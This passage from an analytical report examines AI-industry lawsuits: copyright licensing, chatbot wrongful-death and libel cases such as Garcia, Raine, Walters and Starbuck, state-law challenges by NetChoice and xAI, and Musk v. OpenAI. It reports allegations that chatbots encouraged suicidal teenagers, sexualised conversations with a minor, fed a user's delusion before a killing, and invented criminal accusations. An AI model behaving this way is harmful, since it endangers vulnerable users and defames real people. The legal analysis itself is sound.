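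Thomson Reuters wouldn't sell Ross a licence, so price wasn't the obstacle. Jing considers exclusive deals a more serious threat to competition than the norm of paying, since they can keep everyone else from using the material. Christian Peukert's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (ProMarket, 2025) makes the related prediction that both AI and publishing will become more concentrated unless all developers can get access on similar terms.

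### Ordinary reasons to buy a licence

AI companies may simply want what publishers are selling. Sag notes that OpenAI's deals with News Corp and the German publisher Axel Springer cover articles behind paywalls and let ChatGPT summarise the publishers' material. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news needs today's articles, and its answers may quote or closely paraphrase them. Fair use is a weaker defence for such answers than for training. A direct data feed is also more reliable than a web scraper, which can break whenever a site changes.

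Reddit's deals with OpenAI and Google are even harder to explain as payments for copyright permission. Reddit users keep the copyright in their posts, so Reddit couldn't have sued either company for infringing it. The companies presumably paid to get reliable access and to avoid a dispute over Reddit's terms of service.

Sag also doubts that licences could replace fair use for the largest models. He and Peter Yu calculated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. If courts required permission for everything, even the largest companies couldn't get it. That makes it less plausible that they would deliberately try to establish such a rule, unless they expected it to cover only material from large publishers.

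Companies also license because they might lose. Jonathan Barnett sees the deals as a sign that AI developers lack confidence in their defence, according to the National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI*. The trade publication Digiday suggests that Meta's friendlier approach to publishers is partly an attempt to reduce future legal risk. A publisher that receives regular payments and credit in a chatbot's answers also has less reason to sue or block the company.

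Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that motives are often mixed and that a deal can harm competitors unintentionally. They argue that the companies can't be making these deals only to avoid lawsuits, because they keep fighting other copyright owners whose claims are worth much more. But a company that wanted everyone to pay for training would have little reason to fight those cases so hard. A company could, however, consistently pay for fresh or restricted articles while claiming the right to train on public ones.

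### What would reveal the motive?

The contracts would be the best evidence of why a company paid, but Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* notes that the most visible deals are confidential. A payment for live access to paywalled articles needs no special explanation. It would be much more suspicious if a company paid a high price only for permission to train on old public articles it had already copied. A contract would also be much more suspicious if it required the publisher to charge other developers at least as much, or stated that all AI training requires a licence.

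The behaviour of small companies would also help. If startups with no market to protect buy similar licences at similar prices per article, the material is probably worth the money. If only the largest companies buy them, they may be trying to exclude competitors, or startups may be short of cash. Researchers would need to compare startups that use a lot of licensed material with similar ones that don't, before and after a court relies on the licensing market. A fall in investment in the first group would show that the norm hurts competition, though not that anyone planned it.

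A company's internal forecasts could show whether it signed a deal to hurt competitors. Before signing, it presumably estimates how much the articles will add to its product and how much legal risk the deal will remove. If the price makes sense only when the company also counts the expected harm to competitors as a benefit, Lemley and Noti-Victor are right about that deal. Antitrust agencies can demand these forecasts, and a competitor that sued might obtain them too.

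## What law have lawsuits over AI injuries and false statements produced?

Lawsuits over what chatbots tell people have produced less law than the copyright cases. The best-known rulings come from a federal trial judge in Florida and a state trial judge in Georgia, and no other court has to follow them. The largest group of cases, against OpenAI in San Francisco, grew from eight to 33 in about a year. As of December 2026, it was still unclear whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product.

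### Product, speech, Section 230 and causation

Families who sue over a death usually want the court to treat the chatbot as a product. Under a rule called strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a badly designed product even if it took every reasonable care. Someone harmed by a service, such as a therapist's bad advice, normally has to prove carelessness. In California, once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. If the court decides that the chatbot is not a product, the family can still sue for negligence, but it must then show what a careful chatbot maker would have done, and there are few accepted standards for this.

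Courts have typically seen software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), may matter just as much. Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. It added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be a product. A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the software, so plaintiffs' lawyers focus more on design choices, such as a memory that stores intimate details, than on particular sentences the chatbot wrote.

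The companies also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, which the First Amendment protects. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. The parents had to show that the song was meant to cause suicide immediately and was likely to do so, a standard almost no plaintiff could meet. If chatbot output counts as speech in the same way, many of the injury claims will fail. The argument is less useful in a libel case, because the First Amendment limits libel claims without barring them.

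Section 230 protects online services from liability only for content that someone else provides. A chatbot composes its own answers, and under the statute anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider, so the defence looks weak. Character Technologies didn't raise it when it moved to dismiss the first major chatbot death case, and OpenAI didn't rely on it in its Georgia libel case, but OpenAI listed it among its defences in the first wrongful death suit against it. A company that expects to lose on Section 230 can avoid a bad precedent by not raising it, which costs much less than settling.

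The plaintiff must also show that the company caused the harm. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's negligence. California makes an exception if the defendant's negligence produced a mental condition in which the person couldn't resist the impulse. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend mostly on causation and the facts of each case. The number of users makes causation harder to prove. About 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week, according to OpenAI figures in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Some of those people would have died whatever the chatbot told them, so a family needs evidence from the conversations.

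### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. One chatbot, based on a *Game of Thrones* character, had sexualised conversations with him and told him it loved him. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive business practices.

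Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on an earlier chatbot at Google, left when Google wouldn't release it, and returned in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Garcia argued that Google had helped build the technology and so shared the blame.

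On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. Character Technologies had compared its chatbots to films, books and video games, but she wrote, in a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together" by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, as the Free Speech Center reports, so the company could raise the First Amendment again later.

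Lawyers disagree about what Conway decided on product liability. One commentary was headlined *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after her order. Conway treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not insofar as they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling let the claims continue. It didn't establish that the design was defective or had caused the death, and a judge can revise it before the case ends.

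Conway also allowed the claims against Google to go ahead. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which Futurism notes is hard to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died.

Critics thought the speech ruling was wrong. A commentary from the think tank AEI argued that it would deter companies from developing generative AI if Conway made it final and other courts followed her. In a post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman predicted that the order would encourage lawyers to bring more cases. He left open whether such early wins would turn out to be false hope.

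### The Character.AI settlements

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five suits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms or admit liability. Conway's court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

Without the settlement, the Eleventh Circuit might have become the first federal appeals court to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. Its decision would have bound federal trial courts in its three states, and judges elsewhere would probably have read it closely because the First Amendment is the same in every state. The court could have held that the output was protected speech or that it wasn't speech. It could also have held that the company had no speech rights of its own in the output but that liability would burden users' right to receive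 it. Florida law governed whether the app was a product, so the court could have referred that question to the Florida Supreme Court.

The free speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal Conway's order immediately. The company asked Conway for permission, with FIRE's support, but the case ended without an appellate ruling. The request doesn't fit a simple plan to keep damaging facts away from appeals courts, since few plaintiffs are more sympathetic than the mother of a dead 14-year-old. But on a purely legal question, such as the status of speech, a company may gain more from beating a sympathetic plaintiff, as AOL did against Zeran.

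The timing of the settlement also fits badly with a plan to shape the law. Character Technologies could have paid Garcia before May 2025, while no judge had yet ruled on any of these questions. By settling afterwards, it avoided an appeal and a jury but left a detailed opinion that other families can cite. Fear of a trial explains the timing at least as well. Google had more reason than Character Technologies to think about later cases, since its own chatbot, Gemini, could face the same claims, but no public evidence shows which company pushed for the settlement.

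So far Conway's order has influenced lawyers more than judges. The organisations that brought Garcia's case, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, later filed many of the suits against OpenAI with similar claims. Mondaq's post-settlement review of the cases found that courts had adopted no general theory of what duty a chatbot maker owes or what counts as a defect.

### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

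Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. One of their more effective allegations, described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), was that OpenAI already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm.

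OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that Adam had been suicidal before he used the chatbot, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The terms of use illustrate Galanter's first advantage, since OpenAI wrote them before any dispute arose. But a jury may not be persuaded that a suicidal teenager was to blame for ignoring them.

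Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises all eight cases. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four relied on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. The plaintiffs' court papers cite California's law against helping or encouraging suicide.

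The seven newer plaintiffs asked for a coordinated proceeding. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a murdered woman, objected. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request on 3 February and grouped twelve cases from four counties. It also paused the cases until a new judge took over, so the Raines' earlier case could no longer proceed ahead of the others.

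OpenAI had ordinary reasons to support coordination. It would have to produce documents and witnesses once instead of twelve times, and delay helps a defendant with many cases. But coordination also affects how the law develops. If a dozen judges had separately considered whether ChatGPT is a product, some would probably have said no, and OpenAI could have cited those rulings to the others. It could also have settled the cases assigned to judges who seemed hostile. Now one judge's ruling will cover every case in the group, and OpenAI can't prevent it by paying a few plaintiffs. The order also sends all appeals to California's First Appellate District, whose published decisions bind trial judges across the state unless another California appeals court disagrees or the state supreme court intervenes.

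The group had quickly grown to about two dozen cases by July 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had 33 cases, and OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service, which would end the strict liability claims if the court agreed (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). As far as public reports show, OpenAI hasn't settled any of these cases or taken one to trial, and Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

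The families' lawyers are choosing cases too. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, OpenAI will find it harder to argue, as it has against the Raines, that the boy was already suicidal.

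Other suits raise different causation questions. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice, mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). These plaintiffs don't have to show that ChatGPT caused a suicide, but they are suing over the content of its advice, so their cases look more like the one about the mushroom encyclopedia.

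### Suits outside the coordinated proceeding

First County Bank sued on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, in federal court in December 2025, arguing that the chatbot contributed to his suicide.

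OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to pause the federal case because of the state case, but he refused on 13 April 2026. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A California state judge and a federal judge could therefore each rule on the same conversations, and OpenAI or the estate could appeal the federal ruling to the Ninth Circuit.

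OpenAI tried to stop *Lyons*, though it should have welcomed the case if it wanted the first precedents to come from cases against weak opponents. Jurors may have little sympathy for the estate of a man who killed his mother. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid paying for two sets of proceedings, or it may have thought the evidence about Soelberg's delusions was too damaging to show to any jury.

In Florida, a woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling on that duty could matter beyond this case, since it would address what an AI company must do when a user's conversations suggest violence.

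A court has ordered OpenAI to act in one such case, but the order made little law. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. The judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Such emergency orders are temporary, and judges issue them before hearing full argument, so other courts rarely treat them as guidance.

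Florida and the attorneys general of eight other states have also sued OpenAI, partly over similar harms. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

### Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Meta

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for libel in Georgia in 2023. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that did not involve Walters, and ChatGPT produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Riehl checked the claim, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it.

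The judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but OpenAI won summary judgment on 19 May 2025, two days before Judge Conway's order in *Garcia*. The court gave three separate reasons. First, no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT warned users about errors and Riehl soon knew the answer was false. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and the court was impressed by OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. Third, Walters admitted that he suffered no loss.

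The part of the ruling about warnings is the most useful to AI companies, because nearly all of them display similar warnings. But later plaintiffs can distinguish their cases, for example by showing that someone who read the false statement believed it, or that the company was told about the error and didn't correct it. Each of the court's three reasons was enough to decide the case, so another judge can also accept the result without accepting everything the Georgia court wrote about warnings.

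Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had much better facts. He learned in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was producing false statements that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says he told Meta repeatedly, but the statements continued for months, and a later version added that he had pleaded guilty to a crime. He sued in Delaware in April 2025 for more than $5 million. Meta settled that August, before any ruling on the merits, and a senior executive apologised publicly. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI, and any payment is secret.

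| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Starbuck v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the false statement | One journalist, who didn't believe it | Members of the public, over several months |
| Did the company know? | Walters never asked for a correction | Starbuck says he complained repeatedly |
| Harm | None, by his own account | He alleged damage to his reputation and safety |
| Length of the lawsuit | About two years | Just over three months |
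| Result | Win for OpenAI | Secret settlement |

This is almost exactly what the selection model predicts. The weak claim produced an opinion for the defence, and the strong claim settled without one. A lawyer who looks up chatbot libel will find a ruling that warnings protect the company but no ruling on what happens when the company ignores complaints. But two different companies made these decisions, and OpenAI fought Walters without knowing that Meta would settle with Starbuck. Meta may also have settled for political reasons, since it was trying to improve its relations with conservatives in 2025.

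The settlement may also have encouraged another claim. In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google over similar false statements and asked for $15 million.

### Wolf River v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over the AI summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries said the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. He had sued other firms in the solar business, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading the false claim, and it puts its losses at more than $100 million.

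Wolf River has a far stronger case on harm than the plaintiff in *Walters* did. It can point to lost sales, and people who search for a company before buying solar panels are more likely to believe the answer than a journalist testing a chatbot is. Google could try to rely on Section 230 if its summary had merely repeated another website, but Wolf River argues that none of the linked pages made the accusation, so Google's system must have produced it.

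The two sides first argued over whether a federal or state court should hear the case. As far as public reports show, no court has decided whether the summary was libellous, and the parties haven't settled. The selection model predicts that Google will pay to settle if the evidence of lost contracts holds up. Even a small judgment for Wolf River would be expensive for Google, because it would encourage other businesses to sue over inaccurate AI summaries.

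### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's case is about discrimination, but it raises a similar question about who is responsible for what software does. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in San Francisco in 2023.

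Discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday argued that it only supplied software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of the decision to reject applicants. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue that the software had a disproportionate effect on protected groups. In May 2025 she allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Workday had said that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period the claim covered.

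These early rulings let Mobley's case continue without deciding whether the software discriminated. They still matter to any company whose AI makes decisions for its customers, because the company could become subject to its customers' legal duties. Workday didn't prevent the rulings by settling at the start, when it could have dealt with Mobley alone. Settling to avoid rulings is much harder in a collective action, because other applicants who join have their own claims.

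### Do these cases fit the selection model?

| Case | Status | Who benefited from the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* and four other Character.AI suits | Settled in January 2026 | Mostly plaintiffs, through the May 2025 order |
| *Raine* and 32 other suits against OpenAI in San Francisco | Pending | Nobody yet on product status |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | No judgment reported | The plaintiff, on whether to pause the case |
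| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Decided in May 2025 | OpenAI |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Settled in August 2025 | Nobody |
| *Wolf River v. Google* | No judgment reported | Nobody yet on the merits |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | No judgment reported | Mostly the plaintiff, through preliminary rulings |

Companies settled the claims by grieving families and by Starbuck, while OpenAI took Walters's claim to judgment and won. These outcomes fit a strategy of paying strong claimants and going to judgment against weak ones, but the five Character.AI suits ended together, so there are only three separate outcomes. If each had an even chance of fitting the theory, all three would fit one time in eight. Evidence of a deliberate strategy would require a single company with both a settlement and a judgment, and the table contains none.

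The rulings don't favour the companies much. Only *Walters* ended in a final judgment for the defence. In Albiston's study of family leave cases, most of the detailed opinions explained why an employee had lost. In *Garcia* and *Mobley*, by contrast, the courts wrote long opinions explaining why a claim against an AI company could go forward. The companies could have avoided these opinions by settling earlier, but they may have misjudged the risk or hoped to win their motions.

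OpenAI will provide a better test, because it faces dozens of similar claims of very different strength before the same judge. If it settles with the Raines shortly before a ruling on their evidence but takes a case like the Florida pastor's to judgment, that would be much stronger evidence of selection than these cases have produced so far.

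## Are AI companies using the courts to shape how they are governed?

Since 2021, technology companies and their trade associations have also sued one state after another over laws on content moderation, children's accounts and, more recently, AI. Other lawsuits have concerned who may control an AI company and whether competitors may agree to slow down. The results could decide what governments can require of AI companies and what the companies owe the people they harm.

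### NetChoice's suits against the states

NetChoice, the trade association that supported Tesla's appeal, routinely challenges new state laws that its members dislike. It sues the state's attorney general in federal court, usually before the law takes effect, and argues that the law violates the First Amendment. It asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the law while the case continues. To get one, it has to show that it will probably win.

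NetChoice's best-known case challenged 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could moderate political content. It sued with another trade association, CCIA, which says they stopped both laws from taking effect. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects choosing which posts to show in a feed. But it sent both cases back because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law and not just its effect on one company. Florida's law might be unconstitutional for Facebook's feed but acceptable for direct messages or a payment app, and the lower courts hadn't compared the law's unconstitutional applications with its acceptable ones.

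In June 2026 the Florida trial judge, Robert Hinkle, denied both sides summary judgment, as Masnick and Gellis report on the technology site Techdirt. After five years, NetChoice has a helpful statement from the Supreme Court but no final win.

Its more recent cases have mostly been about children, and in the appeals courts they have gone badly.

| State law | Decision | Result for NetChoice |
|---|---|---|
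| Arkansas, age checks | Trial court, March 2025 | Won |
| California, addictive feeds | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | Mostly lost |
| Ohio, parental consent | Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | Lost |
| Nebraska, age checks and parental tools | Trial court, June 2026 | Mostly won |
| Georgia, access for under-16s | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026 | Lost |
| Florida, limits on children's accounts | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026 | Lost |

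MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that the Nebraska judge blocked the age checks and the parental consent rule, but kept a requirement that parents get a dashboard to monitor their child's account. In Florida, the appeals court reversed an injunction NetChoice's side had won, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. NetChoice also lost its challenge to a Georgia law, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). These losses are binding precedents, unlike NetChoice's wins, which came from trial courts.

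NetChoice has continued to sue, challenging on 13 November 2026 a New York law that makes websites display warnings written by the state. Foster (2026) writes in *NetChoice Sues New York* that the law forces websites to act as the state's mouthpieces. NetChoice makes the same argument against mental health warnings in Minnesota (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*). By the end of the month it had also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). A ruling on compelled warnings would matter to chatbot makers too, since legislators could require similar labels on chatbots.

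### Why a plaintiff has more control

Unlike a defendant, a plaintiff such as NetChoice has some choice about whom to sue, where, and over which law. If five states pass similar laws, it can first challenge the most broadly worded one, in a circuit with helpful earlier rulings, and then cite a win there when it challenges the other four.

A company that sues before a law takes effect can change which facts the judge considers first. A chatbot injury case may begin with a teenager's death, while a challenge to an age-check law can begin with an adult who would have to upload a driving licence to read a discussion forum.

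A company that sues over a new law can also reach an appeals court within a year, because either side can appeal immediately when a federal judge grants or refuses a preliminary injunction. By comparison, the Third Circuit ruled on fair use in Thomson Reuters' case against Ross about six years after the suit was filed.

A plaintiff can also get out of a case that is going badly more easily than a defendant can. Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew the suit that June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court in August.

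NetChoice's record shows the limits of this control. A state that loses can appeal, and it rarely has a reason to accept money to give up its own law. NetChoice can't challenge only the badly drafted laws, because its members have to obey every law that survives. A group that cared only about precedent would probably have left some of these laws alone. Judges can also emphasize facts other than the ones a plaintiff prefers. Masnick and Gellis complain that the Sixth Circuit's Ohio opinion opened with pages of "cherry-picked, out-of-context horror stories" about children and social media.

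Masnick and Gellis also blame internet companies for staying out of a 2025 case in which the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornography sites. The adult industry's trade group brought the case, and most internet companies avoided it because they didn't want to be seen defending pornography. Masnick and Gellis warned that states would use the ruling to defend age checks on other websites, and they think this is now happening. The AI companies faced the same problem with Ross.

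Suing through a trade association such as NetChoice also often lets companies keep their own systems out of the evidence, but the Ninth Circuit has now reduced this advantage. An association can sue for its members only if the court doesn't need the individual members to take part. In the California case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a Ninth Circuit panel rejected most of NetChoice's challenge to limits on personalised feeds for minors. Whether a feed is protected expression can depend on how its algorithm works, and each member's algorithm is different. In a client alert, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the law firm Crowell warned technology companies that associations might now find it harder to sue on their behalf.

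TikTok, Meta and Google then challenged the California feed rules in their own names. Judge Edward Davila (2026) denied all three motions on 5 August in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. If the cases continue, the companies may have to explain under oath how their feeds choose what children see, and plaintiffs in the addiction cases would want those explanations.

### xAI and California's training-data law

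xAI's suit over California's Assembly Bill 2013 is the clearest attempt by an AI company to overturn an AI statute. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether any of it is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it.

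This could help people who sue AI companies. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings might learn a dataset's name and collection dates, although the law doesn't require a searchable list of works. Without the law, she might have to sue before she could ask for this information.

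Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* quotes the company's complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, xAI's lawyers are from Clement & Murphy, whose co-founder Paul Clement argued *Moody* for NetChoice. They seem to have learned from that case. In its request for an injunction, xAI challenged the law as a whole only for being too vague, and based its free speech and trade secret claims on the law's effect on xAI itself.

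Musk's companies had already won similar cases against California. His social network X sued over a law that made platforms report how they moderated hate speech and disinformation. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that parts of the law probably compelled speech on controversial subjects, and California later agreed not to enforce them. X also helped defeat a California law on deceptive AI-made election content, which a federal judge blocked in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230. A repeat player that wins a binding ruling as a plaintiff can cite it in later cases against the same state.

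On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were commercial speech because they help customers choose between AI models, and states have more freedom to regulate commercial speech. He saw nothing political in a customer wanting to know whether a model had been trained on medical data. xAI also argued that the law was vague because it didn't define "dataset", but he noted that xAI used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

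The ruling was far from a complete defeat for xAI, though. Courts mainly use two tests for laws that compel commercial speech. The easier one lets a state require factual, uncontroversial statements that aren't too burdensome. The harder one requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. Bernal thought the law might well pass the easier test, but he applied the harder one. He said xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood.

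The choice of test could matter more than who wins. If the Ninth Circuit upholds California's law but says that every AI disclosure law must pass the harder test, xAI would have to keep publishing its summary. In Galanter's terms, it would lose the tangible part of the case but win a rule that companies could use against laws on safety testing or incident reports. States would then need evidence for each requirement. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* argues for this reason that the suit could upset disclosure rules nationwide even if the company loses. LawAI, a legal think tank, also identifies the treatment of compelled speech as the issue to watch.

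xAI has little to lose in the meantime. The civil liberties group S.T.O.P. says that the company has already complied with the law without apparent harm to its business. If that is right, it is litigating mainly over future laws, or over how much more California might demand under this one. But there is organised opposition, with S.T.O.P. and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief both urging the judges to uphold the law. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal on 18 November, and according to Popular AI the court hadn't published a decision ten days later.

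In April 2026 the company also sued over Colorado's AI Act, which was due to take effect that summer (Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*). The Act covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the suit concerned a broader question than training data. Companies have also asked Congress to override such state laws, which would be much quicker than challenging them one at a time.

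### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the next year. In his lawsuit, Musk said that Sam Altman and others had taken his money by promising a charity that would develop AI for everyone, then used it to build a business that enriched them and Microsoft.

Charity law made this case hard to bring. A donor who makes an ordinary gift usually can't sue over how the charity later behaves, because enforcing the charity's duties is the attorney general's job. Musk had to show that his gifts came with terms he could enforce himself. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI's reorganisation before trial, but she found it a close question whether such terms existed and offered an early trial.

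In May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he had sought $150 billion. OpenAI had argued that it broke no promise and that Musk had sued too late. To the extent that the jurors relied on the argument about timing, they didn't decide whether a charity's leaders may do what OpenAI's did. The judge's rulings on when a donor can sue may be more useful to later litigants than the verdict.

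The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence on OpenAI's structure than the trial did. In October 2025 they allowed the reorganisation after OpenAI accepted conditions, including that the nonprofit keep the power to appoint the company's directors. As in Meta's deal with the states, officials negotiated detailed terms, and no court ruled on what the law required.

Selective settlement was never a realistic option for OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit. Musk is one of the richest people in the world, and he owns a competitor that would have benefited if a court had blocked the reorganisation. Even if he lost, he could gain from the delay and the embarrassing documents. OpenAI filed a counterclaim accusing him of using the lawsuit to harass it.

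### The subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI also used the Musk case to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog. It did so by subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. In federal court, a party's lawyer can issue a subpoena to someone outside the case without asking the judge first.

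That October, Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home while he was having dinner. Encode was then supporting SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, described a similarly broad request, covering journalists and others he had spoken to about the reorganisation.

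OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Calvin and Johnston both said they had received no money from him.

Kwon's explanation is partly convincing for Encode, which had taken a position in the case. Evidence that a rival had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI would also have been relevant to its counterclaim. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for messages to legislators about a bill. The explanation is less convincing for groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the requests didn't seem great.

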